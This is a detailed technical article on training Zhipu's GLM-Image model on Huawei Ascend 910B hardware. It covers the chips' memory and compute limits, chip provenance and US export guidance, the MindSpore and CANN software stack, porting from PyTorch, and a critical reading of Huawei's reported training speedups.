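The memory transfer engine moves data between the large, relatively slow main memory and smaller, faster memories near the cores. For a typical neural network layer, it first copies blocks of the input and the weights from main memory, through a 192-megabyte buffer that all cores share, into small buffers next to the cube unit. The cube unit multiplies the blocks and adds up the results in its own buffer. The core then writes the finished block back to shared memory, and a vector unit loads it, applies the layer's elementwise function and stores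 the output. In a well-written program, the engine fetches the next blocks while the cube unit works on the current ones.

GPU hardware caches handle some of these transfers automatically, but on Ascend the software has to specify them, which creates more opportunities for error. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two large models on 16 Ascend 910 devices. Under sustained load, the service sometimes crashed with error messages about transfer instructions that pointed to addresses outside the memory.

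The cube units stay busy only if the program does enough arithmetic with each byte it fetches. The 910B can perform 294.9 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 184 operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from main memory. (*SGEMM-cube* calculates about 153 for the A100 and 295 for the H100.) Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations. If each number takes two bytes and crosses the memory connection only once, the chip moves 6n² bytes and performs n/3 operations per byte. The matrices therefore need at least 184 × 3 ≈ 550 rows to keep the cube units from waiting for data. The matrices in a 9-billion-parameter model have thousands of rows, well above this minimum.

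The speed of adding two lists of numbers, by contrast, depends on memory bandwidth. Each addition reads two numbers and writes one, which takes six bytes of traffic. At 1.6 terabytes per second, the 910B can do only about 0.27 trillion additions per second, less than a thousandth of its advertised peak. A network contains many such steps between its matrix multiplications, and a chip with faster arithmetic wouldn't speed them up. Fused operators help by combining several steps, so that the intermediate results don't have to go to main memory and back.

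Developers can also choose the shape of a network to suit the chip. In *Pangu Ultra MoE*, Huawei's Pangu Team (2025) simulated about 10,000 versions of a large language model on the 910B before training one. Wider layers made better use of the chip, because widening a layer adds more arithmetic than memory traffic. Among the best designs, reducing the width by several hundred dimensions or more lowered the simulated speed by 4% to 25%. Zhipu could not tailor most of GLM-Image's generator to the chip, because the generator inherited its shape from the language model GLM-4-9B-0414. This makes the generator a fairer test of Ascend than Huawei's own model.

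### Splitting the generator across NPUs

The 910B's 64 gigabytes of memory are more than enough to hold the generator, whose 9 billion parameters take up 18 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. They are not enough to train it, which takes about 144 gigabytes at the usual 16 bytes per parameter. Developers of large models mostly use AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. For each parameter w with gradient g, it keeps two running averages:

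m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then changes the parameter:

w ← w − η(m / (√v + ε) + λw)

Here m follows the recent direction of the gradient and v its recent size. The learning rate η controls the size of each change, λ controls the shrinking, ε prevents division by zero, and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change. (The full method also corrects the averages during the first steps.)

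In mixed-precision training, the chip does most of its arithmetic in 16 bits but keeps a second copy of the parameters in 32 bits. It needs this copy because 16-bit formats are too coarse for small updates. In BF16, for example, adding 0.001 to 1 gives 1, so the update disappears. The 16 bytes for each parameter are then:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit parameter
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit copy
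- 8 bytes for the two running averages

The generator actually needs slightly less than 144 gigabytes because Zhipu froze the table of text embeddings, which needs no gradients or averages. Holding this much takes at least three NPUs, and a whole server of eight is the natural unit. The diffusion decoder, with 7 billion parameters, would need 112 gigabytes if Zhipu trained it the same way.

A developer can decide how much of the 144 gigabytes to divide among the eight NPUs and how much to copy onto every one:

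| What the eight NPUs divide among themselves | Memory per NPU |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 144 GB |
| The 32-bit copy and running averages | 49.5 GB |
| The above and the gradients | 33.75 GB |
| Everything | 18 GB |

The last option saves the most memory but causes the most traffic. Before an NPU computes a layer, it must collect the missing seven eighths of that layer's parameters from the other NPUs. For the whole model, this comes to 15.75 gigabytes, which takes about 0.04 seconds at 392 gigabytes per second. The NPU normally collects these parameters once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass.

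The rest of the 64 gigabytes has to hold the activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. They grow with the number of tokens, so Zhipu's later training stages, with up to 4,096 tokens per picture, needed the most memory. When activations don't fit, a program can discard some and compute them again later, or move them temporarily to the CPU's memory. The Pangu Team did both on Ascend, which required extra computation and data transfer. Zhipu may not have needed either method for a model this small, and it hasn't said how it divided the work.

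### Where the server's chips came from

Huawei designed the Ascend NPU and the Kunpeng 920, the CPU listed in its manual for the 800I A2. The claim of "no US chips" is probably true of Zhipu's servers if it means that US companies didn't supply the main processors. But Zhipu called the hardware domestic, which is harder to establish because Huawei relied on other companies to manufacture the chips.

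Lockwood notes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, fabricated the original Ascend 910. US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and Huawei turned to SMIC, the largest chipmaker in mainland China. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a 910B and found a die from TSMC, although the switch had led observers to assume that SMIC made the chip. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped shipments to a customer, which news reports identified as the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

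Zhipu's servers could contain dies from SMIC, TSMC or both. The name Atlas 800T A2 doesn't reveal which, and Zhipu might not know. A buyer would have to open the chip package to find out.

The high-bandwidth memory beside the die probably came from South Korea. When Huawei was producing the 910B, nearly all such memory came from the Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the US company Micron. A 2025 teardown of the later 910C found memory from the two Korean companies. The US restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, but that didn't affect Huawei's existing stock. Huawei now advertises "self-developed" memory for the newer Atlas 650E on its page *Atlas 800 AI Server*. This suggests that Huawei has since reduced its dependence on foreign memory, but it isn't evidence about the memory in an A2 server.

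The Kunpeng 920 also relies on foreign technology. Huawei designed its cores, but they use an instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor can execute, licensed from the British company Arm. Huawei can keep using the version it has licensed, so this dependence is weaker than needing another company's factory.

Huawei's *Supported Hardware and Operating Systems* lists the Atlas 800T A2 with either Arm or x86 processors, so the server's name doesn't guarantee an Arm-based Kunpeng CPU. Most x86 processors come from the US companies Intel and AMD, though some Chinese companies also make them. Zhipu most likely had the Kunpeng version, since Huawei is unlikely to have promoted a computing base as independent if it ran on Intel CPUs, but neither company has published a parts list. A complete list would also include the network cards, storage controllers and power chips.

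Both TSMC and SMIC depend on American manufacturing equipment, which is the US government's basis for claiming authority over chips made in Taiwan and China.

### US guidance on using Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies about using Ascend chips, naming the 910B, the 910C and a planned successor, the 910D. The agency thought Huawei had likely designed or produced them in violation of US export rules, since the work would have required US technology and a license that Huawei didn't have. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from selling, transferring, financing or using an item while knowing that such a violation has occurred, and the published warning made it harder for companies to claim they didn't know.

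The agency's first announcement went further, stating that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. The agency soon replaced this with a warning about the risks of using them. The new wording was less aggressive, but the guidance's legal argument stayed the same.

Zhipu was therefore promoting its independence from US chips with hardware that the US government considered subject to US law. The practical risk to Zhipu was probably small, because it was already on the Entity List, it operates mainly in China, and Chinese authorities were encouraging companies to use domestic chips. Companies with business in the United States have more to lose. The guidance covers the use of Ascend chips, so it doesn't apply to a company that downloads GLM-Image and runs it on Nvidia GPUs, but a company that rents Atlas 800T A2 servers to train the model further takes the risk that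 the agency described.

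## Software documents on MindSpore and CANN

MindSpore's announcement names only a few features of the software behind GLM-Image. The general documentation for MindSpore and CANN explains more, including how a training step gets from the program to the chip and what a team must change when it moves a model from Nvidia.

### One training step, from Python to the NPU

In a training program, the line `y = ops.matmul(x, w)` multiplies a layer's input x by its weights w. According to MindSpore's *Dynamic Graph*, this Python call triggers code in C++, a faster language, and that code sends the operation to the hardware the user selected.

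The host has to prepare the operator before the NPU can start. MindSpore's *Multi-level Pipeline* divides this work into three steps. The host first infers the shape of the result. If x is 1,024 × 4,096, with one row per image token, and w is 4,096 × 8,192, then y will be 1,024 × 8,192. Next, the host works out the tiling (how to cut the matrices into blocks for the NPU's cores) and calculates how much memory the operator needs. Finally, it reserves the memory and launches the operator.

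CANN provides the program that multiplies the matrices and may offer several versions of it. According to MindSpore's documentation, for compiled networks MindSpore uses an NPU version if there is one, and prefers those with the prefix "aclnn" to the alternative, "aclop", because they perform better. If CANN has no NPU version, the operation runs on the CPU, and if there is no CPU version either, execution stops with an error. Running on the CPU may require moving data to the host and back at every step.

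Huawei's *Calling Built-in CANN Operators* explains that each aclnn operator consists of two functions. One checks the inputs, does the tiling and returns the amount of scratch memory the operator needs. The other places the operator in a stream, which is a queue of work on the NPU. The host can then prepare the next operator without waiting for the result. It waits only when it needs a value from the NPU, for example to print the current loss.

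This works well as long as the host prepares each operator before the NPU needs it. At the 910B's peak rate, the multiplication above takes about 0.23 milliseconds, while adding two matrices the size of y takes about 0.03 milliseconds. If the host needed 0.05 milliseconds to prepare each operator, it would get ahead during the multiplications but fall behind during a run of additions, leaving the NPU idle. One of Huawei's optimizations for GLM-Image reduces this delay.

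In the backward pass, let g be the gradient of the error L with respect to y. For the layer y = xw, the chain rule then gives

∂L/∂x = g wᵀ

∂L/∂w = xᵀ g

where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. The layer before this one needs the first result to continue the backward pass, and the second shows how to change the weights. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass therefore leads to two more in the backward pass, and the host has to prepare those as well.

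### Combining gradients with HCCL

The Huawei Collective Communication Library (HCCL), a part of CANN, combines the gradients from all the NPUs. Its most important operation for this is AllReduce, which gives each NPU the sum of the gradients. HCCL can also do this in two steps. ReduceScatter gives each NPU the sum for one portion of the parameters, and AllGather then gives every NPU all the portions.

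Huawei's *HCCL Overview* lists the Atlas 800T A2 as supported and names three communication algorithms, ring, recursive halving-doubling and mesh. In a ring, an AllReduce among N NPUs takes 2(N − 1) rounds. Recursive halving-doubling pairs each NPU with a different partner in each round and takes only 2 log₂ N rounds. For 64 NPUs, that is 12 rounds instead of 126. Both methods send about the same amount of data, so having fewer rounds helps mainly with small transfers, where each round's fixed delay takes up most of the time. In a mesh, every NPU exchanges data directly with all the others, which should suit the direct links inside an Atlas 800T A2.

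GitCode's *Stream Allocator Feature Analysis* describes how NPUs can start communicating before the backward pass finishes. Gradients for the last layers are ready first, so HCCL can combine them while the NPUs calculate the rest. This requires separate streams for communication and calculation. Events, which are markers that make one stream wait for another, prevent HCCL from sending a gradient before it is complete. Once all the gradients have arrived, each NPU updates its parameters and the next step begins.

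### Dynamic and static graphs

A graph here is a map of a network's operators and the data that flows between them. The training step above ran in dynamic graph mode, MindSpore's default, in which the framework issues each operator when Python reaches the corresponding line. This mode makes debugging much easier because a developer can stop the program at any line and inspect the numbers with an ordinary code editor. That can save days if the error suddenly rises after weeks of training.

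In static graph mode, MindSpore translates a whole function into a graph and optimizes it before running it. MindSpore's documentation gives a small example, which amounts to

(a × 0.5 + b) + (a × 0.5 + c)

Dynamic mode issues five operators for this expression, two of which calculate a × 0.5. Compiling the whole expression together removes the duplicate calculation, leaving four operators. The compiler can also fuse neighboring operators or reorder them to save memory. In another example from the same documentation, peak memory use for the same six operators is 5 gigabytes in one valid order and 4 gigabytes in another.

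How much a developer gains depends on the compilation level. O0 leaves most operators as they are, and O1 fuses some of them automatically. MindSpore reports that O1 is 15% faster than O0 on average but doesn't list the models tested. MindSpore's *Multi-Level Compilation Architecture* explains that at O2, the host sends the whole graph to the NPU, which runs it without further instructions. MindSpore can also run several training steps in a row this way before returning control to the host.

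O2 is the default only for "Atlas training products", Huawei's name for the generation before the A2. Other machines default to O0, where the host still issues operators individually. So choosing static mode on an Atlas 800T A2 would not by itself have fixed the slow-host problem.

Static mode also restricts which Python features a developer can use. The first run of each function takes longer because MindSpore compiles it, and MindSpore recompiles the function whenever an input it treats as a constant changes. Developers often have to switch a function back to dynamic mode to find an error. They can combine the two modes by marking the functions they want compiled with `@jit` and leaving the rest of the program dynamic.

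GLM-Image would have been a somewhat awkward fit for static mode because the number of tokens per picture, and therefore the size of the matrices, varied in the last stage of the generator's training. CANN's graph compiler can plan its streams in detail when all the sizes are known in advance, but otherwise has to plan more conservatively. Developers can reduce the problem by batching pictures of similar size.

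Huawei's account strongly suggests that Zhipu used dynamic graph mode. The first feature in MindSpore's list is a faster way of issuing operators for "dynamic graphs", which overlaps Python execution with shape inference and operator launches. If the whole network had run as a compiled graph on the NPU, little Python would have been left to overlap. Zhipu could still have compiled some functions with `@jit`.

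Dynamic mode sacrifices some speed on Ascend. According to MindSpore's design overview, it leaves less room for optimization, especially on specialized chips. That may be why the optimizations Huawei lists for GLM-Image are faster launching, overlapping streams and ready-made fused operators. All three recover some of the speed that a compiler might otherwise have provided.

### Huawei's software and Nvidia's equivalents

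CANN has roughly the same layers as CUDA. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* compares their drivers, runtimes and libraries, and Yu matches HCCL with NCCL, Nvidia's communication library. The remaining rows of this table match components by function, and some matches are looser than others.

| Layer | What it does | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Turns Python code into operators and computes gradients | MindSpore, or PyTorch with the torch_npu adapter | PyTorch, which Nvidia supports but doesn't own |
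| Graph compiler | Optimizes many operators together | Graph Engine | TorchInductor, which is part of PyTorch |
| Communication library | Combines and distributes data among chips | HCCL | NCCL |
| Operator library | Supplies tuned programs for each operator | CANN operator library | cuBLAS, cuDNN |
| Language for custom operators | Lets developers write their own | Ascend C | CUDA C++ |
| Runtime | Manages memory and streams | CANN Runtime | CUDA Runtime |
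| Driver | Connects the operating system to the chip | Ascend NPU driver | Nvidia GPU driver |

The table can't show how complete each layer is. Many researchers publish their code for CUDA first, and Huawei or its users then have to adapt it for Ascend. Outsiders have also had less opportunity to fix Huawei's software. Huawei made HCCL open source on 30 November 2025, about six weeks before GLM-Image came out, so for most of the project Zhipu probably relied on Huawei's engineers to fix any problems with communication between processors.

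### Moving a model from PyTorch and CUDA

GLM-Image's generator starts from GLM-4-9B-0414, a language model that Zhipu distributes for use with PyTorch. Training it in MindSpore required rewriting the network or adapting an existing MindSpore version, then loading the existing weights into it.

MindSpore's *Model Analysis and Preparation* advises developers to run the original program first, record its accuracy and speed as a baseline, and then look for functions that MindSpore lacks. MindSpore publishes a table of PyTorch functions and their nearest counterparts, but warns that a pair may differ in parameters, inputs, outputs or logic. A different default setting is harder to notice than a missing function, which stops the program, because the program keeps running and the model may learn less well.

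MindTorch, a toolkit for running PyTorch-style code on MindSpore, requires developers to port custom C++ or CUDA operators by hand. Unlike PyTorch, it doesn't let an operator with a custom gradient save intermediate results during the forward pass for use in the backward pass, so the operator has to recalculate them, which takes extra time.

GLM-Image's generator should have been one of the easier models to port to Ascend because it is a fairly standard transformer. Besides matrix multiplication, the main operators in such a model are attention and normalization, and CANN's library already includes both. The library also has operators that combine matrix multiplication with communication between NPUs.

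The code that divides the model among chips has to change as well. PyTorch teams often use a separate library that calls NCCL and has assumptions about Nvidia's hardware built in. MindSpore has its own methods and can automatically choose how to split the model. According to MindSpore, changing one line of configuration is enough to train the same program on many devices. This claim is most plausible for a network written in MindSpore from the start. A team that has carefully tuned its own split would still need to reproduce it or check that the automatic choice is as good.

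### Checking the numbers

A program that runs on the new chip may still calculate the wrong thing. Developers can't test for this by requiring identical results, because different chips add numbers in different orders and so round differently. In BF16, for example, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256 again, and

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Chips usually add up matrix products in 32 bits, which makes such differences much smaller, but some remain. The developer has to decide how large a difference is harmless.

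A common approach is to load the same weights into both versions and compare their outputs layer by layer on the same input. Zhipu could have given both versions of the starting language model the same sentence and compared their predictions for the next word. This tests only the forward pass, so a thorough check would also compare the gradients, and then the error over the first few hundred training steps. MindStudio, Huawei's set of development tools, can automate part of this by recording and comparing the outputs of two MindSpore versions.

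In a field study published in July 2026, Yu had to make twelve changes to the source code of vLLM-Ascend, the program that served the study's two models, one for language and one for medical images. Some changes fixed crashes. Others concerned combinations of features that nobody seemed to have tested, such as image input in a model whose layers were divided between two groups of NPUs.

The worst errors caused no crash. In one case, the program merged several versions of the intermediate results before passing them to the next group of NPUs, which made the versions identical and corrupted the output without an error message. Yu also had to turn off two speed optimizations because they failed with image input. In the end, the image model matched or exceeded its reference scores, with 57.8% on MMMU, a test of questions about images. Yu concluded that the main cost of using the platform was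 engineering effort rather than hardware.

The study covered inference with unusually complicated models, and Yu notes that simpler ones would probably cause fewer problems. It also used PyTorch, so vLLM-Ascend's faults don't carry over to MindSpore. But both frameworks depend on CANN, and training adds a backward pass in which errors can go unnoticed. The CloudMatrix384 paper, which Huawei employees wrote with a partner company, calls porting to Ascend "almost friction-free". That is hard to accept as a general description given Yu's experience, although it may be true of ordinary models.

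### PyTorch on Ascend

Zhipu could have used Ascend without MindSpore. Huawei also maintains torch_npu, an adapter that lets PyTorch send its operators to CANN. In the simplest case, described in Huawei's *Automatic Migration*, a developer adds a few import lines at the top of a training script. The adapter then redirects the script's CUDA calls to the NPU and replaces NCCL with HCCL.

However, if the script contains a test for the name "nccl", the developer has to change it to "hccl". Automatic migration also disables one of PyTorch's compilation functions and doesn't support one memory layout for images. Huawei notes that it can't convert FusedAdam, a popular fast version of the Adam optimizer from an Nvidia library. Developers can replace it by hand with an Ascend version, NpuFusedAdamW.

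According to Huawei's guide, the migration is successful if training finishes and the program saves the weights. This is a weak test, since a model with silent numerical errors would pass it.

The published instructions for running Zhipu AI's GLM-Image on Ascend use PyTorch, torch_npu and Diffusers, a PyTorch library for image generators. MindSpore's announcement links to the repository that contains these instructions, so it also directs readers to PyTorch. This doesn't contradict the claim about training, but if Zhipu trained the generator in MindSpore, as the companies say, someone had to convert its weights to PyTorch. Comparing the two versions would have been another useful check on the MindSpore code.

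PyTorch's main advantage for a company like Zhipu is that the company could keep most of its existing code and move between Nvidia and Ascend as chips became available. New research also tends to appear in PyTorch first, and more engineers know it. Huawei has kept developing its adapter for running PyTorch on Ascend. *TorchNPU* lists support for graph compilation and for FSDP2, PyTorch's method of dividing a model's parameters among chips, so MindSpore is no longer the only framework on Ascend that offers whole-network optimization.

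MindSpore's advantage is that Huawei controls every layer from Python to the chip. Its engineers can change the framework to suit a new operator, or change the operator to suit the framework, without having to follow PyTorch's releases. Static graphs and automatic parallelism were part of MindSpore's design, while torch_npu adds Ascend support to a framework that others built mainly for GPUs. For a customer with direct help from Huawei, this advantage could outweigh the drawback of MindSpore's smaller community.

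Zhipu would have lost much of MindSpore's traditional technical advantage by using dynamic graph mode. Publicity may have been a stronger reason to choose MindSpore. The announcement credits a "full-stack" Chinese computing base, a claim that would have been harder to make with PyTorch, which began at the US company Meta. Huawei's willingness to optimize MindSpore for this model was probably also a reason, though neither company has explained the decision.

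## Speedups Huawei reported for the training run

MindSpore reports that issuing operators faster raised GLM-Image's training performance by 20%, and that running communication and computation at the same time raised it by 10%. It also reports that an operator called COC improved "communication efficiency" by 15%, but that figure doesn't measure how much faster the whole run became.

### Issuing operators faster

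In dynamic graph mode, a single CPU thread issued all the work to the NPU and often couldn't keep up with it. The server's many other CPU cores were little help because they didn't share this task.

Huawei's remedy is to prepare operators in a pipeline. According to MindSpore's documentation, the framework keeps a separate queue for each step: shape inference, tiling and launch. The Python thread only has to put a task in the first queue, and can then go on to the next line of the program with a placeholder for the result that the NPU hasn't computed yet. When an operator is finished in one queue, it moves to the next.

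In the made-up timeline below, four operators (A to D) each take 10 microseconds in Python, 10 in each queue, and 20 on the NPU.

| Time (µs) | Python | Shape | Tiling and memory size | Launch | NPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | A | | | | idle |
| 10–20 | B | A | | | idle |
| 20–30 | C | B | A | | idle |
| 30–40 | D | C | B | A | idle |
| 40–50 | | D | C | B | A |
| 50–60 | | | D | C | A |
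| 60–70 | | | | D | B |
| 70–80 | | | | | B |
| 80–100 | | | | | C |
| 100–120 | | | | | D |

After the first 40 microseconds, the NPU always has an operator waiting. A single host thread would need 40 microseconds for each operator, so the NPU would start them at 40, 80, 120 and 160 microseconds, finish D at 180, and be idle half the time.

The gain is so large here because every operator is short. In a real network, the host can catch up during the big matrix multiplications. If MindSpore's 20% means 20% more training steps per hour, a step that used to take 100 milliseconds now takes 100 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83.3 milliseconds. The pipeline doesn't speed up the NPU's arithmetic, so the NPU must have been idle for at least 16.7 of the original 100 milliseconds.

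The slowest stage limits the pipeline's speed. If Python took 30 microseconds per operator in the example, the NPU would receive a new operator every 30 microseconds and be idle for 10 of those microseconds, however fast the queues were. The queues also run empty whenever the Python program has to read a number back from the NPU, for instance to check that the gradients haven't become infinite.

Huawei had been trying to speed up operator issuing for some time. MindSpore (2024), the July announcement of version 2.3, lists pipelined scheduling for static graphs and direct operator calls for dynamic graphs. Dynamic mode had previously built, optimized and compiled a small graph around each operator. Calling operators directly at least doubled the end-to-end training speed of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Because one software release can make that much difference, a 20% gain is hard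 to interpret unless we know which version Huawei compared against. Huawei may have switched the pipeline off and on in an otherwise identical program, or it may have compared the final program with Zhipu's first working port, in which case other fixes could account for some of the gain.

The gain probably also varied during training. Zhipu trained the generator first on small images of 256 tokens and later on images of up to 4,096. Unless it put many more small images in each batch, each operator finished faster early in training, so the NPU was more likely to have to wait for the host. MindSpore doesn't say which stage the 20% comes from.

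### Separate streams for communication and computation

The second problem was that computation and communication waited for each other. MindSpore mentions synchronizing text gradients, broadcasting image features (one NPU sends its data to all the others in a group) and hybrid parallelism. Hybrid parallelism divides the work in several ways at once, such as by giving each server its own training examples and splitting each layer's matrices among the NPUs in that server.

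With only one stream, a matrix multiplication has to wait for the transfer ahead of it, even if it doesn't need the transferred data. Huawei therefore gave the transfers their own stream. According to MindSpore's *Multi-stream Concurrency*, the framework automatically assigns operators to streams and inserts the events that keep them in the right order. Only the NPU waits on these events, so the host can keep issuing operators.

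If a training step consists of 80 milliseconds of calculation and 20 of communication, one stream takes 100 milliseconds. Two streams could take as little as 80, if every transfer ran at the same time as some unrelated calculation. A 10% gain in throughput would shorten the step to about 90.9 milliseconds (100 ÷ 1.1), so in this example Huawei would have overlapped a little under half of the communication with calculation.

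Both streams use the same memory pool. MindSpore's *Memory Management* describes the pool as a way to avoid repeatedly requesting memory from the device, with an algorithm that gives freed memory to later operators. If each stream had its own pool, neither could use memory the other had freed, which would waste some of the NPU's 64 gigabytes.

Because the host runs ahead of the NPU, it may mark a block of memory in the shared pool as free while the communication stream is still sending data from it. If a calculation then overwrote the block, the other NPUs would receive wrong numbers without anything crashing. The framework therefore has to prevent reuse of the block until an event confirms that the transfer is complete.

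Huawei also let different groups of NPUs use separate communication streams. An NPU can belong to one group inside its server and another that spans several servers. With separate streams, an exchange over the fast links inside the server doesn't have to wait for a slower one over the network. The two exchanges mostly use different hardware, so it's plausible that this sped up training.

Calculations and transfers compete for the NPU's memory bandwidth when they overlap. Ascend's *Computing and Communication Bandwidth Contention*, a page in Huawei's tuning documentation, warns that matrix multiplication and attention can slow down simultaneous transfers. It advises developers to time the program with and without overlap and keep the faster version. Overlap could speed up another model on the same servers by more than 10%, or not at all.

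### The AdamW EMA operator

MindSpore credits the first of its two fused operators with steadying the loss (the measured error) late in the training of diffusion models. The operator combines an AdamW update with an exponential moving average, or EMA, of the weights. A matching operator in CANN's library, Ascend's *ApplyFusedEmaAdam*, first updates each weight w with AdamW. At step t, it divides AdamW's running averages m and v by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ before using them, because both averages start at zero. It then updates s, the average of the weight itself:

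s ← ds + (1 − d)w

d defaults to 0.9999, so each new value of w contributes 0.01% to the average s, which effectively covers about the last 10,000 steps.

Averaging is common with diffusion models because their gradients are noisy. The training program adds a random amount of noise to each picture, and some amounts are much harder to remove than others. Late in training, the weights tend to jump around good values without settling on them. A weight that alternated between 0.9 and 1.1 would eventually have an average within about 0.000005 of 1. Developers usually keep training with the current weights, w, and release the averaged weights, s, as the finished model.

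The average s never affects w, so the loss of the network in training fluctuates as much as it would without the operator. Only the averaged copy gives a steadier loss. Calculating the average in a separate step would give the same benefit, apart from rounding differences. Fusing the steps saves time, but MindSpore gives no figure for how much.

The following rough estimate is for a model with 7 billion parameters, the size of GLM-Image's diffusion decoder. One straightforward implementation of the AdamW and EMA formulas, leaving out the corrections, uses 11 separate operators that read or write 27 numbers per parameter, or 108 bytes at four bytes each. The fused operator reads the gradient, w, m, v and s once and writes back all but the gradient, which comes to 36 bytes. If eight NPUs share the parameters and each moves 1.6 terabytes per second, the update takes about 20 milliseconds instead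 of 59. This saves about 1% of a four-second training step. The host also issues far fewer operators. A team that already used a fused AdamW and only had to add the average would save about 7 milliseconds.

Storing the average at four bytes per parameter also adds 28 gigabytes to the 112 gigabytes of memory that training the decoder would otherwise need.

Huawei lists the operator as available on the A2 training servers but not on the older Atlas training products, so Zhipu's hardware could run it. It is unclear whether it did, because neither company has said specifically that Zhipu trained the decoder on Ascend.

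### COC and tensor parallelism

Separate streams can hide the time a transfer takes only if the NPU has other calculations to run during it. In tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices across several NPUs, there are often none, because the next calculation needs the data being transferred.

A typical block of a transformer multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies an elementwise function f, and multiplies the result by a second matrix B. Two NPUs can share this work by cutting A into left and right halves and B into top and bottom halves:

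f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

Each NPU calculates one of the two terms. To save memory, each may store only half the rows of X (half the tokens) between blocks. An AllGather must then supply the other half before the NPU can start its calculation. Afterward, a ReduceScatter adds the two terms and leaves each NPU with its own half of the rows.

If one NPU holds the numbers (1, 2) and another holds (3, 4), a ReduceScatter leaves the first with 1 + 3 = 4 and the second with 2 + 4 = 6. An AllGather then gives both of them (4, 6), the same result as an AllReduce.

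COC, which Huawei's Pangu Team expands as "communication over computation", breaks up the dependency by cutting the matrices into blocks. The NPU multiplies the first block, then starts sending the result while it multiplies the second. With an AllGather, the communication comes before the multiplication. In PTO ISA's *AllGather + GEMM Communication-Compute Fusion Example*, a sample program for A2 and A3 machines, the NPU starts multiplying each piece as soon as it arrives.

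Ascend's *MC² Operator Performance Optimization* gives an example of this kind of fusion on A2 hardware. A matrix multiplication took 803 microseconds and the AllReduce after it took 1,071, or 1,874 in total. Huawei's engineers split the input's 4,096 rows into one block of 512 and four of 896. They made the first block short because the AllReduce was the slower step and couldn't start until that block was ready. The fused operator took 1,262 microseconds, 32.7% less than the separate steps. This was within 8% of the best possible time for that split, about 1,171 microseconds, which assumes no overhead and allows about 100 for the first block and 1,071 for the AllReduce.

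Cutting the matrices into too many blocks reduces the gain from fusion, because small blocks use the cube units poorly and each block adds overhead. The same guide gives the example of a multiplication that takes 200 microseconds in one piece. If each half takes 100 microseconds, fusion saves 100 microseconds. If each half takes 150, fusion saves 50, and if each takes 200, the fused version is 50 microseconds slower than the original.

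COC is an optional setting in MindSpeed-LLM, Huawei's training library for language models. Huawei Cloud's *Configuration Optimization* (2025) explains that COC splits AllReduce operations if every NPU holds all the tokens, and AllGather and ReduceScatter operations if the tokens are divided among the NPUs. MindSpore's post on GLM-Image mentions AllGather and ReduceScatter. If that passage describes Zhipu's setup, and not just what CANN can do, Zhipu divided the tokens among its NPUs.

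It's unclear how much tensor parallelism Zhipu needed. Eight NPUs can hold the parameters, gradients and optimizer's averages of a 9-billion-parameter generator without it, as long as each NPU stores only a share of them. Tensor parallelism would mainly have made room for larger batches or longer token sequences. If Zhipu didn't use it, COC didn't speed up GLM-Image's training.

The Pangu Team gave a much more informative account of COC in its 2025 paper on a 718-billion-parameter language model. The team used about 6,000 NPUs, split each layer among eight of them, and cut each operation into four blocks. This reduced exposed communication, which holds up the calculation, to about a quarter, with almost no loss of computing speed. The result may not be comparable with Huawei's 15%, although it looks far better, because Huawei could have measured all communication, only the tensor-parallel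 part, or the speed of a single operator.

### From 15% to a share of the training step

Even on a generous reading, 15% better communication efficiency speeds up the whole run only slightly. If exposed communication takes up 20% of a training step and COC makes all of it 1.15 times as fast, it then takes 20 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 17.4% of the original step time. This shortens the step by about 2.6% and raises throughput by 2.7%.

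Speeding up communication saves less time when communication takes up a smaller share of each step. *TurboGR: An Accelerated Training System for Large-Scale Generative Recommendation* (May 2026) describes software for training recommendation models on Ascend, where exposed communication took up less than 6% of the time after optimization. If communication takes up 6% of a step, speeding it up by a factor of 1.15 saves 0.8% of the step.

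The 20% and 10% gains can be combined more directly. If both refer to throughput and are independent, they multiply:

1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32

Training would be 32% faster, so a 30-day run would take just under 23 days. Adding COC under the assumption above would make training about 36% faster. Compounding all three published percentages would give 52%, which is wrong because the third doesn't refer to the whole step.

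The factor of 1.32 is uncertain. MindSpore writes only that each feature improved "training performance". If this means that the time per step fell by 20% and then by 10%, each step takes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the original time, and training is 1.39 times as fast. The gains may also overlap. A transfer in a separate stream can run while the NPU is waiting for the host, so the gains from faster issuing and separate streams may both include the same idle time. In the worst case, the combined gain would be little more than the 20% from faster issuing. The gains from COC and separate streams may overlap too, because a transfer can be hidden only once.

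### The missing baseline

Huawei doesn't name the program it started from or give the number of servers, the batch size, how Zhipu divided the model, or any measurements on Nvidia chips. All the figures come from Huawei, which sells the hardware and develops the software, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements without the training code and those settings.

The number of servers matters most for the 10% gain. Eight NPUs in one server exchange data over fast direct links, so there may be little communication to overlap with computation. Across hundreds of servers, communication over the slower network can take up much more of each step. A gain measured on a small test system may therefore not have carried over to the full run, or may have been larger in the full run.

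If the factor of 1.32 is correct and the NPUs' own work stayed the same, the NPUs had been waiting at least 24% of the time in the old program. The speedup doesn't show how long they still waited in the new one. *TurboGR* reports that, in its finished system, NPUs were idle less than 1% of the time and computation accounted for 94% of the total time. Huawei published no such figures for GLM-Image.

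Huawei had a convenient way to measure model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that goes into the model's necessary calculations. MindSpore 2.3 introduced a function that reports MFU at the end of each pass through the data. A 32% speedup could raise MFU from 20% to about 26% or from 40% to about 53%, and a system in the second case would be twice as fast as one in the first on the same chips.

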